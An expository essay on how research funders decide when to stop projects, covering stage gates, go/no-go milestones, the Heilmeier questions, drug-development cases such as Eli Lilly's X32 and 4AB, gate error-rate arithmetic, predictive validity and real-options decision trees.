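# Stage gates, go/no-go milestones and the Heilmeier questions as models for deciding when to stop research

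## What a kill decision is and the two ways it goes wrong

Organizations that fund long research projects seldom commit all the money at the start. Drug companies, defense research agencies, industrial laboratories and venture investors release it in parts, and many decide in advance when they will review a project and what result would make them end it. Stage gates, go/no-go milestones and the Heilmeier questions (a list that the US defense research agency DARPA applies to every proposed program) are methods for doing this. They are easiest to use where success is eventually clear, as when a regulator approves a drug. Funders of AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, face the same choice, but in their field the final result is hard to observe and early results may not predict it.

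### The terms

A project is a bounded piece of work with an objective, a budget and a team, such as the development of one drug candidate. A program is a group of projects that one office funds toward a common goal. A research agenda is a set of questions and a view of how to answer them. It is looser than a project or program, and it can outlive any project under it. Ending a project frees its people and money on a particular day. An agenda often has no single budget to cut, and the failure of one project under it rarely shows whether the agenda is sound.

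A gate is a scheduled review at which a project continues, stops, waits or goes back for more work. In *The Stage-Gate Model*, the management scholar Robert Cooper calls it a "go/kill and resource-allocation decision point" and lists the typical outcomes as Go, Kill, Hold and Recycle. At Cooper's gates, the senior managers who control the money and staff needed for the next stage make the decision. NASA's equivalent is the "key decision point". After one or more reviews, a named official called the Decision Authority decides whether the project is ready for the next phase (NASA, 2013).

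A milestone is a dated, checkable result that a project has promised, and a go/no-go milestone is one whose failure can end the project. A kill criterion is a result, written down in advance, that would end it. The trial protocol *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* sets two. All patients in the trial have colorectal cancer that has spread to the lining of the abdomen and are due to have surgery with heated chemotherapy in the abdomen. The experimental group also receives drug treatment around the operation. Once 80 patients have finished treatment, the study is to end if fewer than half of the experimental group had the complete surgical procedure, or if major complications are at least 20% higher in that group than in the control group.

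A kill decision is the decision to end a project before its planned completion and release its money and people. Meeting a kill criterion does not always amount to a kill decision. In the cancer trial, an independent committee of a surgeon, an oncologist and a statistician reviews the data and advises the trial's steering committee, which makes the decision. The steering committee may go against the advice but must notify the ethics committee if it does.

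A pause differs from a kill in that the work may start again. ClinicalTrials.gov, the US register of clinical trials, distinguishes the two in its *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies*. A "suspended" study has halted early but may resume, a "terminated" one has halted early and will not resume, and a "withdrawn" one halted before enrolling anyone. For trials that began on or after January 18, 2017, the register requires a reason for the halt, in at most 250 characters. A trial can be terminated for any reason, so the number of terminated trials does not show how many treatments were judged to have failed.

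A change of direction keeps the team and the money but replaces the objective or the method. A budget cut keeps the objective but reduces the resources, often for reasons unrelated to the project's merits. A cut can in effect kill a project. Cooper warns of "approval without resources", where managers vote Go and then assign nobody to the work. Such a project has more or less stopped, though no one has decided to stop it or examined whether it should stop.

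### X32 and 4AB

A false continuation is continuing a project that will fail, despite evidence that should have stopped it. A false kill is stopping a project that would have succeeded. *A More Rational Approach to New-Product Development* (Harvard Business Review, 2008) describes two drug candidates at Eli Lilly that come close to being textbook cases.

In 2001, Lilly began work on a candidate antipsychotic drug that the article calls X32. Three years later, brain imaging in humans showed that little of the drug reached the central nervous system, probably too little to have an effect. The development team kept the project going, arguing that minute amounts should be enough. By 2006, Lilly still did not know whether X32 had any clinical promise. Its managers then handed the molecule to Chorus, a small Lilly unit that did only early-stage testing. Chorus ran new, small clinical experiments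 and showed within seven months that X32 had no therapeutic benefit.

The other molecule, 4AB, had looked promising for certain neurological disorders. Lilly dropped it before any clinical testing because similar molecules affected vision at the doses needed for treatment. When managers asked Chorus to look again, the unit found a new biomarker (a measurable biological sign) to test whether the drug worked, and ran several small trials. These showed no visual problems and a likely clinical benefit. Lilly put 4AB back into development, and by early 2008 it was in late phase II (the second of the usual three phases of human trials), where preliminary data suggested that it was safe and effective.

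The X32 case is the stronger of the two. The imaging result was direct evidence about the molecule itself, and a later test confirmed the failure it pointed to. 4AB was a false kill in the strict sense only if it would have succeeded, and the article's account ends partway through its trials. Harvard Business Review estimates that about 70% of candidates that reach late phase II go on to a successful launch, so 4AB was a good bet in 2008 but not a certain success. The small trials did show that Lilly's stated reason for dropping it was wrong. The company had inferred a side effect from related molecules without checking 4AB itself. The article also recommends the Chorus model to other companies, and X32 is a made-up name, which makes the story hard for outsiders to follow up.

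The article sorts the errors a little differently, by how managers handled evidence. One error is to ignore evidence against a project, and the other is to end a project for lack of supporting evidence when nobody has run the right experiment to find it. On that reading, 4AB was a mistake whatever became of it later. The distinction matters when people judge past decisions, because a company can kill a project on good evidence and be wrong, or kill one carelessly and be right.

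### Why false kills are harder to see

Lilly discovered X32's failure because the project was still running. Large trials would also have exposed the failure, but at far greater expense. But a killed project produces no further data. If Lilly had left 4AB shelved, its files would have shown a candidate dropped for a sensible safety reason, just like the files of a candidate that really did harm patients' sight.

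The false kills that people can name are therefore mostly projects that somebody revived or continued elsewhere. According to Harvard Business Review, Xerox abandoned projects that later drove the success of the companies Documentum and 3Com, and the antidepressant Prozac narrowly escaped cancellation. Nobody knows how many comparable projects were killed and never revived, and the number can't be estimated from a list of survivors.

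High failure rates make the problem worse. According to the article, 80% to 90% of the candidates that enter clinical trials at large drug firms never launch. A committee that killed candidates at random would be right at least 80% of the time, and its record would look respectable. So a company that reviews its past projects is likely to find many false continuations and hardly any false kills, and may conclude that it should kill more projects, whether or not that is true.

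False continuations can also stay hidden for a while. X32 went on for five years without a clear answer, and a project that never reaches a decisive test could go on much longer. The remedy is to run that test. To measure false kills, however, a company would have to continue some of the projects it had killed, or give them to another team as Lilly did with 4AB, and so spend part of the money the kills should have saved.

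### Sunk cost, and why people fix criteria in advance

A sunk cost is money or time that has been spent and can't be recovered. Managers deciding whether to continue a project should ignore it and compare the remaining cost with the value of success multiplied by its probability. Suppose a company has spent $40 million on a drug, needs $10 million more to finish, and sees a 10% chance of earning $60 million. The expected return on the last $10 million is $6 million, so the company should stop, and the same would be true if it had spent $4 million or $400 million so far. But if the chance of success were 30%, the expected return would be $18 million and the company should finish, even though it would never have started had it known the full $50 million cost and those odds.

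The sunk cost fallacy is continuing a project because stopping would mean that the money already spent was wasted. In a 1994 interview quoted in Harvard Business Review, Roy Vagelos, then chief executive of the drug company Merck, described a similar problem in people "so afraid of failing that they are unable to do a critical experiment", one that would show whether years of study could produce a drug. Sunk cost may have played a part in X32 too, but the article does not say so. Its explanations for projects of that sort include powerful champions and the habit of looking only for supporting evidence.

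Whatever the cause, the usual precaution is to set the review date and the criteria before the results arrive. A fixed date means the review happens even if nobody on the project wants it. X32 got its decisive test only after managers had grown frustrated. Setting the criteria early matters because someone can nearly always find a reason to discount a bad result. The X32 team's argument about minute amounts may have been respectable science, but the team was explaining away a scan it had already seen. If it had written down in 2001 how much of the drug had to reach the brain, managers in 2004 could have compared the measured amount with that figure.

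Good news causes the same difficulty in clinical trials. In *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, Ellenberg, Fleming and DeMets (2002) describe a sponsor who sees early data showing little effect on the main outcome and a larger effect on a secondary one, and is tempted to swap the two. They also describe a trial in which a criterion fixed in advance prevented a serious mistake. The trial compared two HIV drugs, ddI and ddC, in 467 patients whom the standard drug had not helped, and was to run until 243 of them had got worse or died. At the first review, in August 1991, 39 patients on ddC had done so, against 19 on ddI. If the drugs were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. But the protocol required much stronger evidence to stop the trial that early, partly because checking the data repeatedly as they accumulate raises the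 odds of a false alarm, so the monitoring committee let the trial continue.

A year later the count was 130 on each drug. At the end it was 157 on ddI and 152 on ddC, with 100 deaths on ddI and 88 on ddC. Ellenberg and colleagues think the trial would very probably have stopped if the first results had become widely known. Doctors would then have treated ddC as clearly inferior because of a difference that later disappeared, and no one would have collected the data that showed this. This is a single trial, which they chose as an illustration, so it cannot show how often early leads disappear.

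A criterion fixed in advance can still be a bad one. A rule to drop every molecule whose chemical relatives affect vision at treatment doses would have killed 4AB promptly and without bias, but the decision would have rested on a wrong guess about the molecule.

### Where the devices came from

Space engineering, defense research, medicine and consumer industry each developed methods for deciding when to stop research, most of them between 1960 and 1990. Several of the commonly cited dates need qualification.

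- 1960: The statistician Peter Armitage published *Sequential Medical Trials*, which, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, codified for clinicians the methods of analyzing a trial while its data are still coming in.
- 1965 to 1968: NASA issued a directive on phased project planning in October 1965. It divided a project into advanced studies, definition, design, and development with operations. Levine (1982), in *Managing NASA in the Apollo Era*, adds that the agency had been phasing its planning all along, and that the directive was mainly a way to make practice uniform and give top management at least one more point at which to intervene. Detailed instructions came only in August 1968, with NASA's *Phased Project Planning Guidelines* (1968).
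- 1967: A task force under Bernard Greenberg advised the US National Heart Institute that large trials needed outside experts to review them, and a way of ending a trial early if it could no longer meet its objectives. The report circulated for two decades before its formal publication in 1988. Halperin, DeMets and Ware (1990), in *Early methodological developments for clinical trials*, credit its recommendation of periodic data review with stimulating research on the statistics of interim analysis.
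- 1974 to 1995: Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, conceived a seven-level scale of technological maturity in 1974, and formal definitions followed in 1989, according to NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. This probably explains why National Academies Press' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels* places the scale's introduction in the 1980s. A white paper of 1995 extended it to nine levels.
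- 1975 to 1977: George Heilmeier ran DARPA. These are the years of his tenure, and DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* gives no separate date for his eight questions, the last of which asks for the mid-term and final "exams" that will check for success.
- 1986 to 1990: Cooper's company dates his process to 1986 in Stage-Gate International's *Stage-Gate Recognized for its Impact on Industry*, while Cooper himself says that the term "Stage-Gate" first appeared in print in 1988. An article for managers, Cooper (1990), in *Stage-gate systems*, followed two years later.

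Cooper saw his own process as a descendant of NASA's. In *Perspective third-generation new product processes* (1994), he counts the NASA-based process of the 1960s as the first generation and the stage-gate systems of the following decades as the second, which he already criticizes as too slow and bureaucratic.

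## The argument for stopping early, and the gate as an imperfect test

The case for stopping projects at scheduled early reviews rests on six premises. A premise can hold in one field and fail in another, and how a failure damages the argument depends on which premise fails.

1. Most projects that start will fail. If most succeeded, a gate would have few failures to catch, and its mistakes would fall mainly on good projects.
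2. Later stages cost much more than early ones. If they did not, an early stop would save little, and an organization might as well finish each project and look at the result.
3. Interim evidence predicts final value. Without that, a gate is a lottery that reduces the number of projects and leaves the same proportion of good ones.
4. The people who decide act on the evidence. If they explain it away, as the X32 team did with its brain scans, the organization pays for a review that changes nothing.
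5. The money and people that a stop releases go to better uses. If a laboratory moves a specialized team to a project that is no more promising, or keeps paying it to do nothing, the stop gains nothing.
6. The prospect of being stopped does not make the work worse. If it leads researchers to pick safe topics, hide bad results or leave, the projects that reach the gate are poorer than they would have been without it.

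If all six premises hold, scheduled early stops raise an organization's output per unit spent. The size of the gain depends on quantities the premises don't specify, such as how well interim evidence predicts final value. A gate that stops many failing projects can still lose money overall if it also stops a few very valuable ones.

### Failure rates and costs in drug development

Drug development has the best records of how often projects fail. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collects 60 published failure rates for drugs that entered human trials between 1963 and 2017. The average was lowest in the 1980s, at about 80%, and reached 91% in the 2000s and 2010s. Several of the authors belong to organizations that promote or develop non-animal testing methods ("NAMs"), so they have an interest in showing that current methods fail. But commercial data show a similarly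 high failure rate. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* puts the likelihood of approval, the share of drugs entering human trials that are eventually approved, at 6.7% for 2014 to 2023.

The exact figure is disputed. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, object that earlier studies behind the usual 10% benchmark for success covered short periods or combined the pass rates of separate phases in a biased way. Still, the lowest of the 60 failure rates that Filipova and colleagues found is 69%, so the premise that most projects fail seems to hold here.

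Failures include false kills and drugs that companies dropped for other reasons, however, so a failure rate doesn't measure the share of candidates that were bad to begin with. In the studies that Filipova and colleagues reviewed, commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons accounted for about 23% of failures on average, and some of those drugs might have worked.

Costs rise steeply from stage to stage. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimated from trial contracts and other data that a company spends $7.1 million on one drug in phase I, $21.0 million in phase II and $89.3 million in phase III. Dropping a drug after phase II therefore saves the company about three times what it has already spent on that drug's human trials.

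The early stages look less cheap once the cost of failures is included. Sertkaya and colleagues account for failures by dividing the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it will reach the market. With their success rates, phase I costs about $57 million per approved drug and phase III about $154 million. Phase III is then less than three times as expensive as phase I, compared with more than twelve times before the adjustment. Over the whole process, failures triple the cost of an approved drug, from $172.7 million to $515.8 million. A company can therefore spend a great deal on early work even if it stops every bad project promptly.

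### How a gate changes the odds

A gate passes some projects and stops others, and it makes mistakes, so the statistics of medical tests apply to it. Here, a project counts as good if it would succeed when completed, and bad otherwise. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good projects that the gate passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad projects that it passes. A perfect gate has a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%, while a coin toss has 50% for both.

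Every good project the gate rejects is a false kill. A bad project that passes is a false positive even if the evidence looked excellent at the time, so not every false positive is a false continuation.

Suppose that *A* good projects and *U* bad ones reach the gate. Then *A* × TPR good projects pass, and so do *U* × FPR bad ones. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a surviving project is good:

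odds after the gate = (*A* / *U*) × (TPR / FPR)

Each gate therefore multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) apply this rule once for each stage, from drug discovery through preclinical testing to clinical trials.

A gate with a true positive rate (TPR) of 50% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5% passes half of the good projects and 5% of the bad ones. If 25 of 100 projects are good, it passes 12.5 good projects and 3.75 bad ones on average. The odds that a project is good rise tenfold, from 1:3 to 10:3, and the share of good projects rises from 25% to about 77%. But the gate also kills half of the good projects. If 75 of the 100 had been good, the same gate would have killed 37.5 good projects on average to remove fewer than 24 bad ones.

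A further gate with the same error rates would raise the odds to 100:3, leaving about six good projects and hardly any bad ones. That holds only if its errors are independent of the earlier gate's. The company would learn little from repeating a test that the survivors have just passed, because TPR/FPR for the repeat would be close to 1.

### What false kills cost in a simulated pipeline

The odds rule measures the proportion of good projects among those that survive, but not how many good projects were stopped or what they were worth. In *The Burden of the “False‐Negatives” in Clinical Development*, Burt, Button and colleagues (2017) simulated phase II and phase III trials to estimate the financial cost of both kinds of mistake.

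In their main case, 100 drugs enter phase II and 25 of them work. Phase II is the gate, and its TPR is the trial's statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. Its FPR is the significance threshold, which sets how often a useless drug passes by luck. Survivors enter phase III, where each must succeed in two trials with 90% power, so a good drug passes 81% of the time and a bad one 0.25% of the time. Burt and colleagues assumed that a standard phase II study costs $40 million, that phase III costs $163 million, and that each successful drug returns $2.5 billion. Larger phase II trials cost more, with a discount for scale.

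| Phase II gate | FPR | TPR | TPR/FPR | Good / bad drugs entering phase III | Good drugs surviving both phases | Profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5% | 50% | 10 | 12.5 / 3.8 | 10.1 | 18.6 |
| Higher power | 5% | 80% | 16 | 20.0 / 3.8 | 16.2 | 28.5 |
| Stricter threshold | 1% | 50% | 50 | 12.5 / 0.8 | 10.1 | 16.2 |
| Lenient threshold, 95% power | 20% | 95% | 4.75 | 23.8 / 15.0 | 19.2 | 33.1 |

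Raising the power from 50% to 80% increases the cost of phase II from $4.0 billion to $8.2 billion, but six more good drugs survive, and Burt and colleagues estimate that profit rises by 52%. Keeping even 50% power under the stricter threshold requires more patients, which adds $2.9 billion to the cost of phase II. The stricter threshold keeps three more bad drugs out of phase III, which saves about $0.5 billion there, but it lets no more good drugs through and lowers profit by 13%.

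The most profitable gate has the worst TPR/FPR and lets 15 bad drugs into phase III, four times as many as the status quo. It is the most profitable because rejecting a good drug costs far more than passing a bad one. Each bad drug that passes wastes $163 million on phase III. Each good drug rejected means giving up an 81% chance of $2.5 billion, less the $163 million, or about $1.9 billion. On these figures, saving one good drug justifies letting through as many as eleven bad ones. This works because phase III stops nearly every bad drug before it reaches patients. A lenient early gate would be much more dangerous without a reliable final test.

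The result also depends on how many of the candidates are good drugs. When only 10% are, higher power beats the status quo only if the cost per patient is fairly low. Raising power from 50% to 80% carries 7.5 more good drugs past phase II if 25 of the 100 candidates are good, but only three more if ten are, and the company still has to run the larger trial on all 100. Burt and colleagues regard overall success rates below 10% as rare. In Norstella's figures, 28% of drugs pass phase II, 55% of those pass phase III and 92% of those win approval, so about 14% of the drugs that enter phase II reach the market. The true share of good drugs must be somewhat higher, because the trials reject some of them, but it could easily lie between the simulation's 10% and 25% cases.

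Those pass rates also cast doubt on what Burt and colleagues assumed about current practice. In their simulation, 16% of drugs pass the standard phase II and 62% of those pass phase III. With the lenient gate, the figures are 39% and 50%. The actual rates, 28% and 55%, fall in between, which suggests that companies are already more lenient than the simulation assumes. This would fit with *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (2022), which notes that randomized phase II trials are often designed with a higher false positive rate than the final trials so that they need fewer patients. It describes a cancer trial that needed considerably fewer patients than a yes-or-no rule would have required, because its planners put a "consider" zone between go and stop. If such leniency is common, companies already have part of the gain shown in the simulation.

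The average ranking of the four gates stayed the same when Burt and colleagues varied the costs, returns, effect sizes and share of good drugs over 10,000 simulated samples, although the ranges of profit overlapped. But they found the lenient gate by searching for the most profitable combination of error rates, so it ranked first in the main case, as expected. They also assumed that companies consider only efficacy and always stop a drug that misses the threshold. Real companies also weigh safety and competition, and sometimes continue after a weak result.

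### Predictive validity

Burt and colleagues chose the error rates of their gates, whereas Scannell and Bosley derive them from the predictive validity of the evidence. Predictive validity is how closely the ranking of projects on an interim measure matches their ranking on the final outcome. They express it as a correlation coefficient, where 0 means the measure carries no information about the outcome and 1 means it ranks projects perfectly. Predictive validity differs from reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree. A laboratory can make a test more reliable by enlarging the sample, but a larger sample does not correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

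In Scannell and Bosley's model, every drug candidate has a score on the interim measure and a true final value. The two follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions, with a given correlation. A candidate passes the gate if its interim score is above one threshold, and it is good if its final value is above another. Scannell and Bosley use the correlation and the two thresholds to calculate the share of passing candidates that are good.

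A company can also raise that share by setting a stricter threshold, but then it needs more candidates. If it accepts only those that score at least 2.32 standard deviations above average, it must test about 100 to find one. At 3.09 standard deviations, it must test about 1,000. Its throughput, the number of candidates it can test, therefore limits how strict it can be. The model shows how much throughput is worth compared with a better test.

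Over much of the range that Scannell and Bosley examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the share of good candidates more than testing ten times as many. In some cases it could make up for a hundredfold difference in the number tested. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a later article by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, gives an example in which one candidate in 1,000 is good and the company tests 10,000. Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance that a candidate that passes is good, from 5% to 10%. Without a better test, the company would have to test about 40 times as many candidates to get the same improvement. Few scientists would notice the difference between 0.4 and 0.5, since telling two such correlations apart with confidence can take hundreds of samples.

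Extra throughput does help when the scores are informative enough and cost little. In *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug discovery programs, each program could make up to 200 molecules. Scoring 20 molecules by computer for every one tested raised the success rate from 7% to 73%. This is compatible with Scannell and Bosley's model, in which extra throughput helps a great deal when the test is good and hardly at all when it is poor.

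Scannell and colleagues see the same effect in the history of antibiotics. In the 1930s Gerhard Domagk found the first sulfa drug by testing probably no more than several hundred dyes, partly in infected mice. Decades later the drug company GSK ran 67 screens of up to 500,000 compounds each against isolated bacterial proteins and found no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in people. In the model, the best of 200 compounds on a test with a correlation of 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of ten million on a test with a correlation of 0.2. But nobody measured the correlations of the real tests. GSK also had a harder task than Domagk because it wanted drugs that kill many kinds of bacteria, and its compounds may have been poorly suited to that task.

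The correlations are hard to measure, and false kills hard to see, because rejected candidates produce no further data. Scannell and colleagues recommend estimating predictive validity anyway, partly from how well a test has worked on drugs whose effects are known. They also apply the idea to committees, whose go/no-go judgments rank projects too. If a committee's members are biased or ask for the wrong information, the ranking can be much worse than the data would allow.

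Like the phase II simulation, this is a model, and its main result depends on good candidates being rare. Scannell and colleagues limit it to cases where fewer than about 10% are good, which fits the laboratory stages of drug discovery better than human trials. The normal distribution also matters, because a company that picks the best of 10,000 relies on the correlation holding among the very highest scorers, where a real test may behave differently. Scannell and Bosley often, but not always, got similar results with other distributions. Neither their model nor Burt and colleagues' covers the last three premises of the argument. Both assume that projects stop at once when they fail the gate, and that having a gate doesn't change the quality of the candidates.

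### Gates that predict only the next gate

The odds rule requires TPR and FPR to be measured against the final outcome, and companies rarely know those rates. They can see fairly soon how many of the projects that pass one gate also pass the next, so they may be tempted to judge the gate by that instead.

Suppose that 100 projects, 25 of them good, face a laboratory screen and then an animal test. The screen is very good at picking projects that will do well in animals, but the quality it detects is unrelated to whether a project will help patients. It passes 40% of the good projects and 40% of the bad ones, which leaves 10 good and 30 bad. TPR/FPR is 1, so the odds that a project is good are still 1:3, and the screen has stopped 15 good projects. The screen looks successful because the pass rate in the animal test goes up, but at best it has saved the cost of testing some projects that would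 have failed in animals.

Adding a gate can make the surviving group worse. Scannell and Bosley show that this can happen when two measures agree closely with each other but one has little connection with the final outcome. Suppose the original measure has a correlation of 0.5 with final value, and the added one has a correlation of 0.9 with the original but only 0.2 with final value. Among projects with equal scores on the original measure, those that score higher on the added one tend to have lower final value, so selecting for high scores on both favors the less valuable projects. Agreement between two tests is therefore poor evidence that either is valid. Tests work better together when each is related to the outcome but not to the others, although fewer projects will pass them all.

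Stacking similar gates also works less well than using one good test. In Scannell and Bosley's calculations, finding one good candidate requires testing 14 with a single gate that has a correlation of 0.9, 33 with two gates at 0.7, and 70 with three gates at 0.6. Even then, candidates that pass the two or three weaker gates are less likely to be good than those that pass the single gate.

Recent data on drugs developed with AI show how long it can take to overcome this problem. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of such programs at small drug companies passed phase I in the latest three-year period, a substantially higher share than among comparable programs without AI. Phase I mainly tests safety, so a high pass rate there could just mean that more drugs would fail later. If so, their pass rate in phase II should have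 dropped, but it was on par with that of the other programs. This is encouraging, but the group is small, and too few of the drugs have been through phase III to show whether more will be approved.

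## Option value, decision trees and staged venture financing

Whether a gate is worth having depends on its error rates, the cost of the remaining work, the value of success, and whether the organization really stops projects that fail the test. The option to abandon is the right to stop funding a project once the organization knows more. The organization can estimate the value of that option with a decision tree, a diagram that branches at every decision and every uncertain result.

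### A project with and without the right to stop

Suppose a project has two stages. Stage 1 costs $1 million and stage 2 costs $10 million. Success pays $60 million, failure pays nothing, and the initial chance of success is 15%.

A company that had to commit to both stages at once would pay $11 million for an expected return of $9 million (15% × $60 million). It would lose $2 million on average, so it should turn the project down.

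Now suppose that stage 1 ends with a perfect test of whether the project will succeed. The company always pays the first $1 million. In 15% of cases it continues, pays another $10 million and collects $60 million, and in the other 85% it stops. The project is then worth −1 + 15% × (60 − 10), or $6.5 million. It is worth more because the company avoids wasting $10 million in 85% of cases, even though the technology is the same.

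Real tests make mistakes. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, the tree has these two branches after stage 1:

- The project passes 29% of the time (12% when it is good and 17% when it is bad). Its chance of success is then 12/29, or 41%. Stage 2 has an expected return of $24.8 million for $10 million, so the company continues.
- The project fails the test 71% of the time (3% when it is good and 68% when it is bad). Its chance of success is then 3/71, or 4.2%. Stage 2 has an expected return of only $2.5 million, so the company stops.

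The project is now worth −1 + 29% × (24.8 − 10), or $3.3 million. The test rejects a fifth of good projects, but it makes this one worth starting. Without the right to stop, the company would have declined the project and earned nothing, so in this case the right is worth the full $3.3 million.

### When the payoff is very large

If success pays $400 million, the 4.2% chance that remains after a failed test is worth $16.9 million. Stage 2 still costs $10 million, so the company should continue. It would also continue after a pass, so the test doesn't affect the decision.

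| Payoff ($ million) | Commit to both stages | Imperfect test, stop on failure | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −2 | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 8.1 | 12.5 |
| 400 | 49 | 44.1 | 57.5 |

With these error rates, a company loses money by obeying the gate when the payoff is above about $237 million. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) excludes such cases from its model of startup investment because the first stage is irrelevant as an experiment if the project is still worth funding after a bad first result.

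A more accurate test would again affect the decision. At a payoff of $400 million, failing the test justifies stopping only if the remaining chance of success is below 2.5%. With the false positive rate still at 20%, the true positive rate would have to exceed about 88% to meet that threshold. A project's supporters can abuse this arithmetic by claiming a payoff big enough to justify continuing after failing almost any imperfect gate, and the payoff is often the least certain number in the tree.

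The calculation assumes the company can afford every project worth funding. If money is short and similar projects are waiting, the gate becomes useful again even at $400 million. A new project run through the gate costs $3.9 million on average and has an expected return of $48 million. The $10 million needed to finish a project that fails the gate would therefore buy about $123 million of expected return if spent on new projects, compared with $16.9 million from finishing it.

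### What a test is worth

The value of information is how much more a company can expect to earn with it than without it, if the company makes the best decision in each case. The imperfect test is worth $3.3 million when success pays $60 million, $4.1 million when success pays $100 million, and nothing when success pays $400 million. Information that could not change a decision has no value in this sense.

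In *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2015) apply the idea to a startup that needs $11 million and has a 1% chance of being worth $1 billion. An investor who paid the whole sum at once would lose $1 million on average. Suppose an experiment could first show whether the chance is really 10% or zero, with a one-in-ten probability of finding that it is 10%. If it is 10%, the investor pays $11 million for an expected $100 million, a gain of $89 million. Because this happens only one time in ten, an investor who would refuse to fund the startup outright should still be willing to pay up to $8.9 million for the experiment.

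A cheaper experiment also makes larger projects possible. If the experiment costs $5.5 million, the second stage can cost up to $45 million before the whole plan stops being worthwhile. The example assumes, however, that the experiment never rejects a startup that would have succeeded (a true positive rate of 100%). An experiment that sometimes did so would be worth less.

### SmithKline Beecham's valuations

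In a 1998 Harvard Business Review article, Paul Sharpe and Tom Keelin described how the drug company SmithKline Beecham used decision trees to divide its development budget among projects. According to a summary by R&D Today, each project's tree gave an upper and a lower valuation, and a selection panel debated the figures until everyone was content with them. An independent group of internal consultants then selected a portfolio and presented it to the panel. The panel could then discuss which projects to fund without arguing again about what each was worth.

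This order of work made it harder for a project leader to resist a cut. HSTalks' *Using decision analysis to optimise R&D investment*, a lecture on the case, gives the example of a leader who protests that the company will lose $10 million in value by cutting the project. The managers can agree that the project is worth finishing on its own figures and still justify the cut, because the same money will earn $15 million elsewhere.

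The reported benefits are large, but they are forecasts. *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* (2013) cites a 1998 study by Sharpe that estimated a $2.6 billion increase in the portfolio's expected value, for an effort that cost several million dollars. R&D Today mentions a projected threefold improvement in return on assets. A company that moves money toward the projects with the highest estimated value will see its estimated total rise whether or not the estimates are accurate, and it will tend to pick projects that somebody has overvalued. *Making R&D Portfolio Management More Effective* concedes that a link between good portfolio management and better financial results is very difficult to prove.

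### McGrath's case for treating research as options

In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, usually by a fixed date. The buyer can lose no more than what they paid for the option. *Real Options Analysis* credits Stewart Myers with coining the term "real options" in 1977 for applying option theory to investments such as multi-stage research. Companies became seriously interested in the mid-1990s, starting with those in oil and gas.

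Rita McGrath, a management scholar at Columbia University, extended the theory to new technology in *A real options logic for initiating technology positioning investments* (1997). She argued that a company can invest in ways that make the option more valuable, rather than simply wait for uncertainty to resolve. *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, 2004) recommends spending little until the main uncertainties are resolved, investing in stages, looking for projects with a large possible gain, and keeping their risks separate so that one failure does not bring down the rest.

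Uncertainty looks more attractive under her approach than in an ordinary budget. A project certain to return $9 million for a cost of $11 million is not worth starting. The project in the decision tree has the same expected return and full cost, but it is worth $3.3 million with an imperfect test, because the company can keep the good outcomes and avoid many of the bad ones.

Some evidence suggests that companies invest in this way. McGrath and Nerkar (2004), in *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies*, studied a large sample of drug companies' patents and found their research investments consistent with options reasoning. But the study examined what leads companies to take out new options, not whether they abandon old ones, and the value of the method depends heavily on whether they do.

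### Whether anyone exercises the right to stop

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that open-ended research often doesn't work like a stock option. A stock option has an expiry date and a market price that its owner cannot influence. A research project usually has neither, because its team works to improve the result and the company can nearly always extend the deadline.

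Nobody can prove that a project has failed for good. A team that misses a milestone with the time and money it had might still reach it with another year or a different method. If one group of customers rejects a product, another may buy it. A setback can also suggest a new direction, and the project then continues for a reason that played no part in the decision to fund it. The more freedom a team has to change its methods and its market, the harder it is to say when the option has expired.

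Adner and Levinthal add that managers at different levels have different reasons to stop. An executive with many projects holds a set of options and can accept losing one. The manager of a single project is, in their phrase, "being the option", and knows less about the alternatives and may have a career at stake. Managers at one high-technology firm told them about a "death row" of projects that kept surviving after the company had formally marked them for termination.

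A valuation that assumes the company will stop can then be badly wrong. In the example with the $60 million payoff, the company approved the project as worth $3.3 million, but if it always finds a reason to continue after a failed test, it is back to losing $2 million on average. It would then have done better with the cruder method, which rejected the project at the start. The expected gain falls to zero if the company ignores about 62% of failures.

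Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to limit the project in advance, with milestones, strict deadlines and a narrow target market. They admit that a company that stops a project under these limits may throw away a discovery that was useless for the original purpose but valuable for another. They therefore think options reasoning suits well-specified investments, such as an overseas factory or a license, better than the development of a new technology with many possible uses.

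McGrath and her colleagues reply that abandonment is only one kind of flexibility. A company can also delay a project, change its scale or use the results for something else, and all of these add to an option's value. They object to rigid criteria because people write them when they know least. If a team learns during a project that its original assumptions were wrong, the criteria based on them are probably wrong too.

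They list other ways to make stopping easier, drawn from research on failing projects. A company can announce a spending limit, put new people in charge, make the costs visible, or have someone other than the project's originator evaluate it. In their view, disasters such as the satellite-telephone venture Iridium happened because nobody applied options reasoning with discipline.

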